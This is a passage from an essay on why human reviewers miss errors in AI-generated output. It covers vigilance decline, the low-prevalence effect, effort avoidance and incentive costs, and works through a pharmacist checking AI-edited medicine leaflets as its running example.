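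Accuracy declined equally in both groups. The group with the standard in memory responded more slowly. When the researchers counted any response after 1.5 seconds as a miss, that group was less accurate overall, but its accuracy still did not decline more steeply. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest difference in the rate of decline, but the results showed no sign of one.

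Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, had thirty people judge pairs of lines that appeared for 150 milliseconds. Participants raised false alarms on 3.2% of the non-targets when they compared the lines with each other and on 2.8% when they compared them with a remembered length. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably. The researchers had expected more false alarms with the remembered length, and they suggest that keeping a standard in mind may help people stay engaged between items.

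These experiments suggest that working from memory takes longer. A pharmacist with no deadline can take the extra time, but one with the printer waiting may make errors instead. The results don't show that a pharmacist should work from memory, because a single line length is far easier to remember than eight criteria, and a remembered criterion can be wrong. Having the approved text on the desk doesn't remove the memory load, since the pharmacist still has to remember a line for a second or two while looking from one document to the other.

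### Why attention fades

According to resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than people can restore it. The theory predicts that harder tasks will produce a steeper decline and that rest will help. People rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic, according to the National Academies Press chapter. In one 40-minute study, participants' reported fatigue more than doubled.

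According to mindlessness theory, checking gets worse because the task is monotonous. When almost every item needs the same response, people start responding automatically and miss the exceptions. If the theory is right, people should do worse on easier, duller tasks, and variety should help. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence for both theories. Some experiments found a steeper decline when the task was harder, and others found that people did better when it was more varied or engaging. Moderate difficulty may work best, but researchers have not always replicated that result.

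A third explanation is opportunity cost. Attention spent on one task is unavailable for others, so people weigh, perhaps without realizing it, whether to continue or think about something else. As a dull task goes on, the alternatives become more attractive. If this is right, offering rewards and making the task more interesting should slow the decline even without rest.

Thomson and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the total amount of attention stays the same but control over it weakens. They argue that the mind wanders by default and that people need control to keep it on a task. Their theory predicts that mind wandering will increase as performance falls. Studies have found that it does, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider the theory largely untested and find its explanation of why control weakens rather abstract.

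Feedback helps test whether people lose motivation or run out of attention, because it can motivate them but should not restore a depleted supply of attention. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had 595 students watch for a zero among similar shapes that flashed for 40 milliseconds. During ten-second breaks between blocks of the nine-minute task, half the students saw their accuracy for the previous block and the others saw only a countdown. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it.

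Both groups had the same amount of rest, so depletion alone can't easily explain the difference. The result fits opportunity cost and weakening control better, though it doesn't show which is right. Robison and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which false feedback helped, so the benefit can't come only from learning about one's mistakes. But they found several published experiments in which feedback made no difference.

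The causes may vary from one task to another. In their editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline. None of these theories directly explains why the response threshold rises. One explanation is that people expect too many targets at first and become more cautious as they learn how rare targets are.

Breaks are easier to arrange than feedback. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. In Robison's study, ten-second breaks without feedback did not prevent it. We can't tell from these results how long a break should be because the tasks were too different, but a pause every ten edits would inconvenience the pharmacist very little.

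Feedback requires knowing the right answers, but nobody knows in advance which of the AI's 40 edits contain violations. A team could plant a few known violations and tell the reviewer afterwards how many they caught, as long as someone removed any the reviewer missed before the leaflet went to print.

### Does the decline affect people who set their own pace?

Reviewing differs from these experiments in several ways, most of which favour the reviewer. One is that the text stays in view. Robison's shapes were visible for 40 milliseconds and Curley's lines for 150, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one, whereas the pharmacist can reread edit 17. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detections don't decline at all when signals stay in view. But rereading only helps if the pharmacist realises that a second look is necessary.

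The pharmacist also works more slowly, making six comparisons a minute at ten seconds each. Parasuraman's slow condition had 15 items a minute, and sensitivity didn't fall even when people had to remember the standard. So even if Parasuraman was right, his result gives little reason to expect a reviewer to lose sensitivity at this speed.

The reviewer can also slow down when necessary. Gartenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes during a task with two letters and found that every stage, from finding the first letter to pressing the key, took longer as the session went on. Because the letters soon vanished, people also became less likely to look at both. With unlimited time, slowing down might only have made the session longer. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better when they control the pace. But that control also lets them hurry or skip comparisons.

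The reviewer has to respond to every edit, whereas people in most vigilance experiments respond only when they see a target. Responding every time may not help much. Skinner, Cook and colleagues required a response to every image, and the threshold still rose.

The evidence is mixed for tasks more complicated than watching for a flash, such as reviewing. The National Academies Press chapter describes an experiment by Jerison in which people watched three displays at once and their performance began to decline almost immediately. But when Adams and colleagues had people monitor up to 36 sources for several hours, performance showed little or no decline, although people still missed signals. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes*, a study of a cognitive monitoring task, found that lapses of attention increased over time but had only modest effects on people's responses.

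Finally, the stakes are different, because missing a target in a laboratory harms nobody. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline is largely a product of experiments that force people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also worsens during automated driving and military monitoring, but they cite a study of people reading mammograms in which sensitivity did not fall over time. Reading mammograms is more like reviewing than driving is, since the image stays in view and the reader has to decide about each one.

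### The last file in a code review

Code review is a more direct test because reviewers read at their own pace and can go back to earlier material. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to five files. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the positions of those two files for about half the participants.

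According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but one defect in the code left out level 2. To find this defect, reviewers had to compare the code with a stated requirement, much as the pharmacist compares an edit with criterion 1. When the file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last.

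The other defect was a missing "break", an instruction that stops a program from running on into the next case. Programmers can recognise this familiar pattern without consulting the documentation. Of those who saw it first, 52% found it, compared with 43% of those who saw it last, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that position matters more when a defect takes more mental effort to find, although they tested only one defect of each kind. For the leaflet, this would mean that being near the end raises the risk of missing a changed dose more than the risk of missing "the patient" in place of "you".

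Finding one defect made no difference to whether people found the other, so the subsequent search misses described in the previous section don't explain the result. Time spent on each file might explain it, since the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Reviewers may have grown tired, or they may have put less effort into the last file. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies because a break helps someone who is tired but not someone in a hurry to finish. Afterwards, 73% of reviewers said that the file's position had not affected whether they found the documentation defect.

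The effect is much harder to see in everyday work. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 sets of proposed code changes and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for 57% of files in first position and 62% of those in thirtieth. Overall, a file's position had almost no relationship with later bug fixes.

The crudeness of the measure may be part of the reason. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes, and a bug fix doesn't prove that an earlier reviewer missed anything. Only large changes have a thirtieth file, so the effect of position is hard to separate from the effect of size. Position is also only a rough guide to when someone read a file, because many reviewers don't follow the displayed order. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Bouraffa and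 colleagues in which 45% departed from it, often to start with the largest changes.

Fregnan's experiment is the better evidence about cause because the researchers assigned file order at random. Rahman's data suggest the average effect in practice is small, but the effect could still be large for violations that a reviewer can find only by checking a written requirement.

Changing the order of the checks is an easy precaution. If the pharmacist makes eight passes through the leaflet and always starts with edit 1, edits 36 to 40 come last every time. Starting each pass five edits further on (at edit 1, then 6, then 11) would put each group of five last only once. The pharmacist could also start with the passes that need the approved text and leave sentence length until the end.

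## Why are rare violations missed more often?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated X-ray images of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that misses in that study rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

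The leaflet is close to the harder condition, because only four of the pharmacist's 320 comparisons, or 1.25%, involve a violation. But up to four of the 40 edits, or 10%, could be faulty. Nearly all the experiments used pictures and asked for one decision about each, so they don't show whether the rate per comparison or the rate per edit would affect how often a reviewer misses violations.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. According to the news report *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half showed cancer. Kunar and colleagues cite the study as evidence of the effect in clinical work, and Peltier and Becker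 (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite it for miss rates as high as 30%.

### Why people overlook rare targets

One explanation is that people stop searching too soon. When targets are rare, they answer "no target" faster and so inspect less of each display. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study in which 10% of displays contained a target. In 76% of the misses, people had never looked at the target. A pharmacist who approves an edit after making only three of its eight comparisons makes the same kind of error.

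In the other 24% of misses, people looked at the target and still didn't report it, which fits a higher response threshold. The pharmacist might see that "twice a day" has replaced "every 12 hours" and decide it is close enough.

Becker and colleagues favour a third explanation, a higher activation threshold. People look directly only at items that attract enough attention, and items that resemble the target attract more. If rarity raises the amount needed, people will pass over some targets however long they search.

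One study tested whether people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early. In it, 193 people looked for a letter among 24 similar shapes. In one version, the shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, and people couldn't end a search early because there was no "no target" button. They still found a smaller share of targets at 10% prevalence than at 40%, and the gap was about as large as with still images. In a second experiment, people looked for two letters at once, one rare and one more common. Stopping early should have affected both equally, but people still missed the rare one more often.

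If the same thing happens with text, telling reviewers to take longer may not help much, because nothing draws attention to a missing warning. Requiring reviewers to open the approved text for every edit, suspicious or not, would address that problem more directly.

Some misses may just be hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people no longer missed rare targets more often when they could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that later experiments didn't replicate this. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, conclude that letting people correct answers helps in simple searches but not in difficult ones. An undo button is easy to add, but it probably won't help reviewers catch many missing warnings.

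### Feedback can make the effect larger

The best summary of the evidence on thresholds is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target prevalence of 40% to 60% with one of 30% or less, usually 2% to 5%. Response thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance.

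These results don't rule out the other two explanations, because when people never look at some targets, the resulting misses can look like the effect of a higher threshold, as skipped comparisons did in the leaflet example.

Telling people after every item whether they were right increased the shift in threshold by 0.97 standard deviations, although the estimate is imprecise (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing, which probably encourages them to keep doing so. Feedback at the end of each block made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for it came from one publication.

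Reviewers of AI output seldom learn whether each decision was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how far their thresholds would rise. The average shift of 1.80 combines studies with and without feedback. Shifts were 0.97 larger with feedback, which implies a shift of very roughly 0.8 or more without it. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals published only the striking results, but Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are the more likely reason.

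Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people started to include in it borderline items they had previously left out. The leaflet's seventh criterion, that a reader without medical training can follow the wording, is vague enough for this to happen. A pharmacist who sees few confusing sentences might object to fairly clear ones.

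Raising the threshold for flagging violations can be right when they are rare, as the leaflet's ratio of 79 to 1 showed. Suppose half of all items are violations, and a reviewer misses 7% of them and raises false alarms on 7% of the acceptable items. If prevalence drops to 1% and the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer would miss about 53% of the violations at the threshold that gives the fewest errors. The people in the 2005 experiment missed 30%, so their threshold may have been too low by this standard. But when misses do more harm than false alarms, the threshold should be lower than the one that gives the fewest errors.

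### Does a more accurate AI make review less safe?

If people miss more violations when violations are rare, a more accurate AI might seem to make review less safe. The miss rate does get worse, but usually fewer violations get through. In Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on limiting how much material reaches human reviewers, the number of undetected errors is the product of three quantities:

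undetected errors = number of items × error rate × miss rate

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 items, 500 of which contain a violation, and a reviewer misses 7% of the violations. Then 35 get through. If a better AI produces only 10 violations and the reviewer misses 30% of them, 3 get through. Even a reviewer who missed all 10 would let through fewer than 35.

However, the reviewer catches fewer violations for the time spent, with 465 in the first case and only seven in the second, which is about one for every 143 items. Staying careful is hard when it yields so little, and Naito cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that paying supervisors to stay alert costs more as an AI becomes more accurate.

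More violations can get through if the number of items grows enough. At the second AI's error and miss rates, 35 violations would escape in about 11,700 items. Naito gives a hypothetical example with a smaller improvement in accuracy, in which AI-assisted development triples applications to a review agency, better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

Suppose the agency used to receive 1,000 applications, 10% of them harmful, and missed 20% of the harmful ones. It would have approved 20 harmful applications. If it now receives 3,000, 5% of them harmful, it approves 30 at the same miss rate. If the miss rate rises to 25% because harmful applications are rarer, it approves 37 or 38.

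Volume can jump quickly. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But one month's spike doesn't show that the workload has permanently tripled. Volume is less of a concern for a pharmacy that produces a fixed number of leaflets than for an office that has to accept whatever people send.

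The benefit would also be cancelled if, in the example with 1,000 items, the three remaining violations were about twelve times as harmful on average as the original 35. That could happen if the AI had learned to keep sentences short and use the right name for the medicine but still occasionally changed a dose. People might also use a more accurate AI for riskier work.

### Every criterion has its own prevalence

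A reviewer may find many violations overall and still be poor at finding one rare kind. Mitroff and Biggs studied this with data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Thirty of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time they appeared, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. Their paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, draws on millions of trials and reports a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players found it.

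The players were not professional screeners, so these percentages won't carry over to a pharmacist, but they show how an overall detection rate can mislead. Suppose a batch of leaflets contains 20 violations of criterion 6, which requires "you" instead of "the patient", and two wrong doses. A reviewer who found 92% of the wording violations and 27% of the wrong doses would catch 86% of all violations but miss most of the dangerous ones.

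Frequent violations of one criterion may do little to keep a reviewer alert to violations of another. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people were better at finding a rare tool if another tool appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, correcting "the patient" twenty times may not prepare the pharmacist to notice a missing warning.

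Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. When reward favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger influence. Telling a reviewer that doses matter most may therefore only partly offset the rarity of wrong doses.

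A team that records violations should therefore count them separately for each criterion. Checking fewer criteria in each pass would also ensure that the reviewer looks specifically for the rare violations, although nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces the low-prevalence effect in text.

### Most remedies have failed

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to make people miss fewer rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker, these included making people respond more slowly, having two people search together, and adding frequent targets to help people find rare ones, but only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Chen and Howe note a partial exception, which is that adding frequent targets helped when they belonged to the same category as the rare one.

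In the burst experiment, people searched 1,000 baggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target and people learned whether they were right. The miss rate for rare targets fell to about the level for common ones, but false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed roughly the same. Two later studies, of cytologists and of baggage screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

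Another approach is to change the question people are asked. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back in a later study when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. Similarly, a pharmacist could pick the most doubtful edit in each batch but might then wrongly decide that it was fine.

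A team could also choose its reviewers more carefully. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and explained more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets using five measures: visual working memory, vigilance, control of attention, introversion and performance when half the displays contained a target. The last was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.67, and a short test with many violations is much easier to run than one with hardly any. The students were looking for a T among L shapes, though, so an employer would first need to check that a similar test works for text.

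### Bad news, pledges and a reason to care

Kunar and colleagues tested whether motivation helps. In their mammogram experiments, people without medical training searched 500 images, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block of the first experiment, some participants read false feedback saying that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. They missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity didn't change. False praise didn't affect errors. When the researchers criticised people for both misses and false alarms, false alarms still rose and misses no longer fell reliably.

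Lying to professional reviewers about their performance would be hard to defend even if it worked better. Asking them to sign a pledge to search carefully involves no deception. Signing such a pledge reduced misses when people looked for letters, but not when they looked for cancers. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying hard on the medical task.

In the last experiment, some participants read a passage about the dangers of wrong diagnoses, and others read neutral facts about breast screening. The first group missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's finding that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The passage may have worked because it explained why errors mattered instead of only asking for more attention. But each group had just 20 people, and a similar passage might help less with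 people who already know how dangerous errors can be, such as pharmacists checking doses.

### Planting violations

Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets through the work instead of grouping them in bursts. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with known targets, each followed by feedback, raised detection of the real targets about as much as a burst did. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

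The benefit was specific to the kind of target planted. When people looked for both T and O and every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. In an eye-tracking version, people inspected about the same number of shapes with planted targets as without, but with them they more often looked first at shapes resembling the planted letter. They also failed to look at the target in only 12.5% of the displays that contained one, compared with 17.8% without planted targets.

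Planted targets improved detection even when nobody told people which targets were planted. Detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4% overall in that experiment, which also included a group that got feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because a planted target that people overlook can't change their expectations. Their recommendation is compatible with the meta-analysis, since feedback on planted targets reminds people that targets exist, while feedback on every item mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

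Planting more targets doesn't guarantee better judgement. Chen and Howe planted enough to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%, about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones, and compared this with having two people screen every image. In their test with simulated tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms and left sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, about the same. Their groups were small, and Becker's false-alarm rates were too low to measure sensitivity properly, so neither study settles whether planting improves it.

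Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts fictitious guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners at once when they spot one. It is used mainly to train and monitor screeners, and those who fall below a standard have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and its performance data are classified.

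Naito similarly proposes that institutions reviewing AI-assisted submissions run periodic audits, inserting known errors to see whether detection is getting worse. At Becker's ratio of one planted item to five real ones, the pharmacist would get eight planted edits along with the leaflet's 40 real ones. Checking the planted edits would add about 11 minutes at ten seconds per comparison.

Eight planted edits are too few to reveal much about one review. Ten leaflets would contain 80, and a pharmacist who found 60 of them would have a detection rate of 75%, give or take about ten percentage points. If the same pharmacist also found 30 real violations, the best estimate would be that the leaflets had contained 40 and that ten remained. This estimate is reliable only if the planted violations are as hard to find as the real ones. An obvious error such as "Take twelve tablets" would make the detection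 rate look too high.

Spreading the planted edits evenly over all eight criteria would probably be a waste, because people improved little at finding targets that the researchers seldom planted. A computer can check sentence length and word count, so the team should plant changed doses, missing warnings and new medical advice instead.

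## Why do reviewers choose to skip comparisons?

Reviewers skip comparisons partly because each one takes effort and rarely finds a violation. Even a rested pharmacist who could recognise every violation might decide the next comparison isn't worth ten seconds. Whether skipping it is sensible depends on how likely a violation is, how much harm it would do, and who would be harmed.

### People avoid mental effort

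Psychologists call the tendency to choose the easier of two equally rewarding options the "law of less work". The early evidence came mostly from studies of physical effort, many of them in animals. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested whether people also avoid mental effort. Participants in their six experiments chose freely between more and less demanding tasks.

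Other researchers have since reused the method described in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*. People pick one of two patterns on a screen and then see a coloured digit. Depending on the colour, they judge either whether the digit is odd or even or whether it is above or below five. One pattern rarely requires them to switch between these judgements, while the other usually does. The researchers tell people they can change patterns whenever they like and favour one if they start to prefer it.

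In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier pattern 65% of the time. They were almost as accurate on the harder one (93% against 95%), and people with higher IQ scores avoided it slightly more. So inability can't be the main reason for avoiding it.

How often people choose the easier task seems to depend on how much easier it is. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 46 of 50 people mostly chose the easier of two visual judgements. But *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people had little preference between two tasks of similar difficulty. For a reviewer the difference is often large, because approving an edit takes one click, while checking it means finding the matching line in another document.

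People could avoid mental effort without disliking it, so *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) examined how effort feels. It combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people rated 358 tasks on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Tasks that took more mental effort were also more frustrating. Of the 15 factors tested for an influence on this relationship, including education and type of task, only region made a difference, with effort somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia.

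In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) give the association as β = 0.85 but argue that it doesn't show thinking is unpleasant in itself. They say the questionnaire measures how difficult a task is, which may differ from how intensely people think about it. They also doubt that the studies included much thinking that people chose to do. David and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle that millions of people play chess for fun.

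Reviewers rarely choose what they review, so the example of people enjoying chess doesn't apply well to them. The point about difficulty is more relevant, because many comparisons are easy but repetitive, and the meta-analysis doesn't show how unpleasant those are.

People will accept effort if the reward is high enough. In *The Decision to Engage Cognitive Control Is Driven by Expected Reward-Value*, researchers trained people in a habitual response, such as reading a word. They then offered one payment for that response and another for a response that took more concentration, such as naming the colour of the ink. The expected payment influenced which response people chose.

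### When is a comparison worth ten seconds?

If effort is a cost, a comparison is worth making to the reviewer when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the comparison involves a violation, r is the chance that the reviewer would recognise it, L is the loss the reviewer would bear if it got through, and c is the cost of looking.

In the leaflet, four of the 320 comparisons involve a violation, so p is 1/80, and the pharmacist recognises 90% of the violations examined. Suppose every violation that gets through comes back to the pharmacist, who then spends ten minutes putting it right. The expected saving from one comparison is

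1/80 × 0.9 × 600 seconds = 6.75 seconds

which is less than the ten seconds it takes. Making all 320 comparisons would cost the pharmacist 53 minutes and save 36 minutes of rework on average. If only half of the missed violations ever came back, it would save 18.

A comparison would save more time than it takes if each miss took up more than about 15 minutes of the pharmacist's time, or if more than one comparison in 54 involved a violation. But checking whether an edit has removed a warning (criterion 2) might take 30 seconds. Even if these violations were four times as common as the average, at one in 20, each check would save only 27 seconds on average. A reviewer who followed the rule would therefore soon stop looking for omissions, which AI rewriting often produces.

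Reviewers also have more reason to skip a comparison when time is short, because time spent on one item leaves less for the rest. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After such promotions, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### What changes when patients bear the loss

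So far the calculation includes only the pharmacist's time. A patient who never reads the warning about bleeding could suffer harm far worse than the loss of ten minutes.

Suppose a missed violation does as much harm on average, including harm to patients, as losing ten hours of work. This is a crude way to value an injury, but it measures harm and effort in the same unit. One comparison is now worth 1/80 × 0.9 × 36,000 seconds, or 405 seconds. The pharmacist should be willing to spend nearly seven minutes on a comparison, and it takes only ten seconds.

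The pharmacist only has to care about 2.5% of this loss, or 15 minutes, to make the comparison. Professional conscience or fear of an investigation could easily make them care that much. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from paid online participants to pharmacists.

An average also hides large differences between criteria. A 22-word sentence breaks criterion 4 but probably hurts nobody, while a wrong dose could kill someone. If the pharmacist has to skip a check, it should be the one for sentence length.

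### Sensible triage or a bad guess?

Skipping can be a reasonable way to divide limited time. Suppose the pharmacist knows from experience that two of the four violations will probably fall under criteria 1 and 3 (doses and new advice). Those criteria account for 80 comparisons, so each has a 1 in 40 chance of involving a violation and saves 13.5 seconds on average. The other 240 save an average of only 4.5 seconds each. A pharmacist who counted only their own time would make the 80 comparisons and skip the 240, spending 13 minutes to save 18. This uses their time better than checking everything or nothing, but the two violations under the other criteria would reach patients.

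However, the rule only works if the reviewer knows how common violations are, and reviewers who skip comparisons have trouble learning this. A pharmacist who makes 60% of the comparisons finds about two of the leaflet's four violations. If they treat the skipped comparisons as clean, they will conclude that one comparison in 160 involves a violation, when the true figure is one in 80. The next comparison then seems worth 3.4 seconds instead of 6.75, so they have even less reason to make it. They could get close to the true figure by dividing the two violations by the 192 comparisons they made, but they would need to keep count of those comparisons.

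Reviewers may also overrate their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident, which fits the idea that they save effort where they expect it to matter least. But people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. A reviewer who does the same might skip a comparison, believing they would have noticed any serious violation on a first reading.

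These explanations call for different responses. Better information about error rates would help a reviewer who has misjudged the odds, but not one who knows the odds and doesn't bear the loss from a missed violation. It could even lead to more skipping if violations turned out to be rarer than the reviewer thought.

### An experiment that changed the odds, the stakes and the effort

If reviewers follow something like the rule, they should check more carefully when errors seem common or when they are paid for accuracy, and flag fewer errors when flagging takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied all three in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online, and only the extra work made a clear difference.

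Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct under the rules at the bottom of the screen. For example, a correct figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount instead of a percentage. The task was a small version of checking AI output against stated criteria. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors, and they measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

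To change how likely errors seemed, Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct for some people and all wrong for others. Seeing three errors in a row had no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven figures, although it should have made them more suspicious. The researchers suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Three tables may also have been too few to change anyone's habits.

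To raise the stakes, Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. This made no reliable difference either, but it was a weak test. Participants already received £1.95 for the task, and a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus is worth 7.5 pence on average, or less than a penny per table. The researchers acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, and that people may already have been doing their best. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites meta-analytic evidence that financial incentives improve performance in more traditional settings.

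When participants flagged a figure, half only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the correct value. Accepting a figure took no extra work in either group. Those who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures. They missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, which is what a higher threshold for flagging would produce.

Overall accuracy was 68% for people who had to type and 66% for those who didn't, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. But accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, and with a blood thinner a miss is usually worse. A pharmacist who has to write a replacement sentence for every rejected edit may start to find more of the edits acceptable.

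Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct it. A pharmacist working alone could get some of the same benefit by flagging violations with a single click and doing all the rewriting at the end. The experiment didn't test either arrangement. Someone would also have to keep track of the postponed corrections.

### Sceptics flag more

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical missed fewer errors than those who were keener on AI and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms.

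One explanation, based on the rule, is that someone who trusts the AI expects fewer errors and sees less reason to look for them. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. The mix of figures also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven were wrong. A person who objected more often would tend to score higher without being any better at telling right figures from wrong ones. In the leaflet, where violations are rare, the same habit would mostly produce false alarms.

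Choosing reviewers for their dislike of AI would therefore be premature. It would be more useful to tell an enthusiastic reviewer how many errors the AI has made under each criterion, though nobody in this experiment received that information.

Some errors were hard to catch whatever people thought of AI. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the written rules to spot. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity.

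A low chance of recognising a violation also makes looking for it less worthwhile. If the pharmacist's chance were 31% instead of 90%, one comparison in the leaflet would save 2.3 seconds of rework instead of 6.75. David and colleagues describe research in which people tried harder as a task became more difficult, but only while success seemed possible. In one experiment, a cardiovascular measure of effort rose over the first three levels of difficulty, but people held back at the fourth, which was impossible. Reviewers may likewise give up on a criterion they don't understand, in which case explaining it would help more than a bonus.

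### Why a better AI makes careful checking more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that it costs more to keep people checking carefully as an AI improves. Their argument applies when an employer can't see how much effort reviewers make and pays them according to whether the final output is correct. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything earns almost as much as one who checks.

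Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a check at five pence, checking catches 90% of errors, and the employer pays a fixed sum for each correct item. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of being paid by nine percentage points, so the payment has to be at least 56 pence to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking adds only 0.9 percentage points, and the payment has to be at least £5.56. The employer also has to pay this on nearly every item, including the 99% that the AI got right.

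Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p and a reviewer who puts in effort e corrects it with probability q(e), so the chance that the final output is correct is

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

A reviewer's effort only matters in the fraction p of cases where the AI is wrong. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the payment needed to sustain any given effort provably grows at least as fast as 1/p as p falls.

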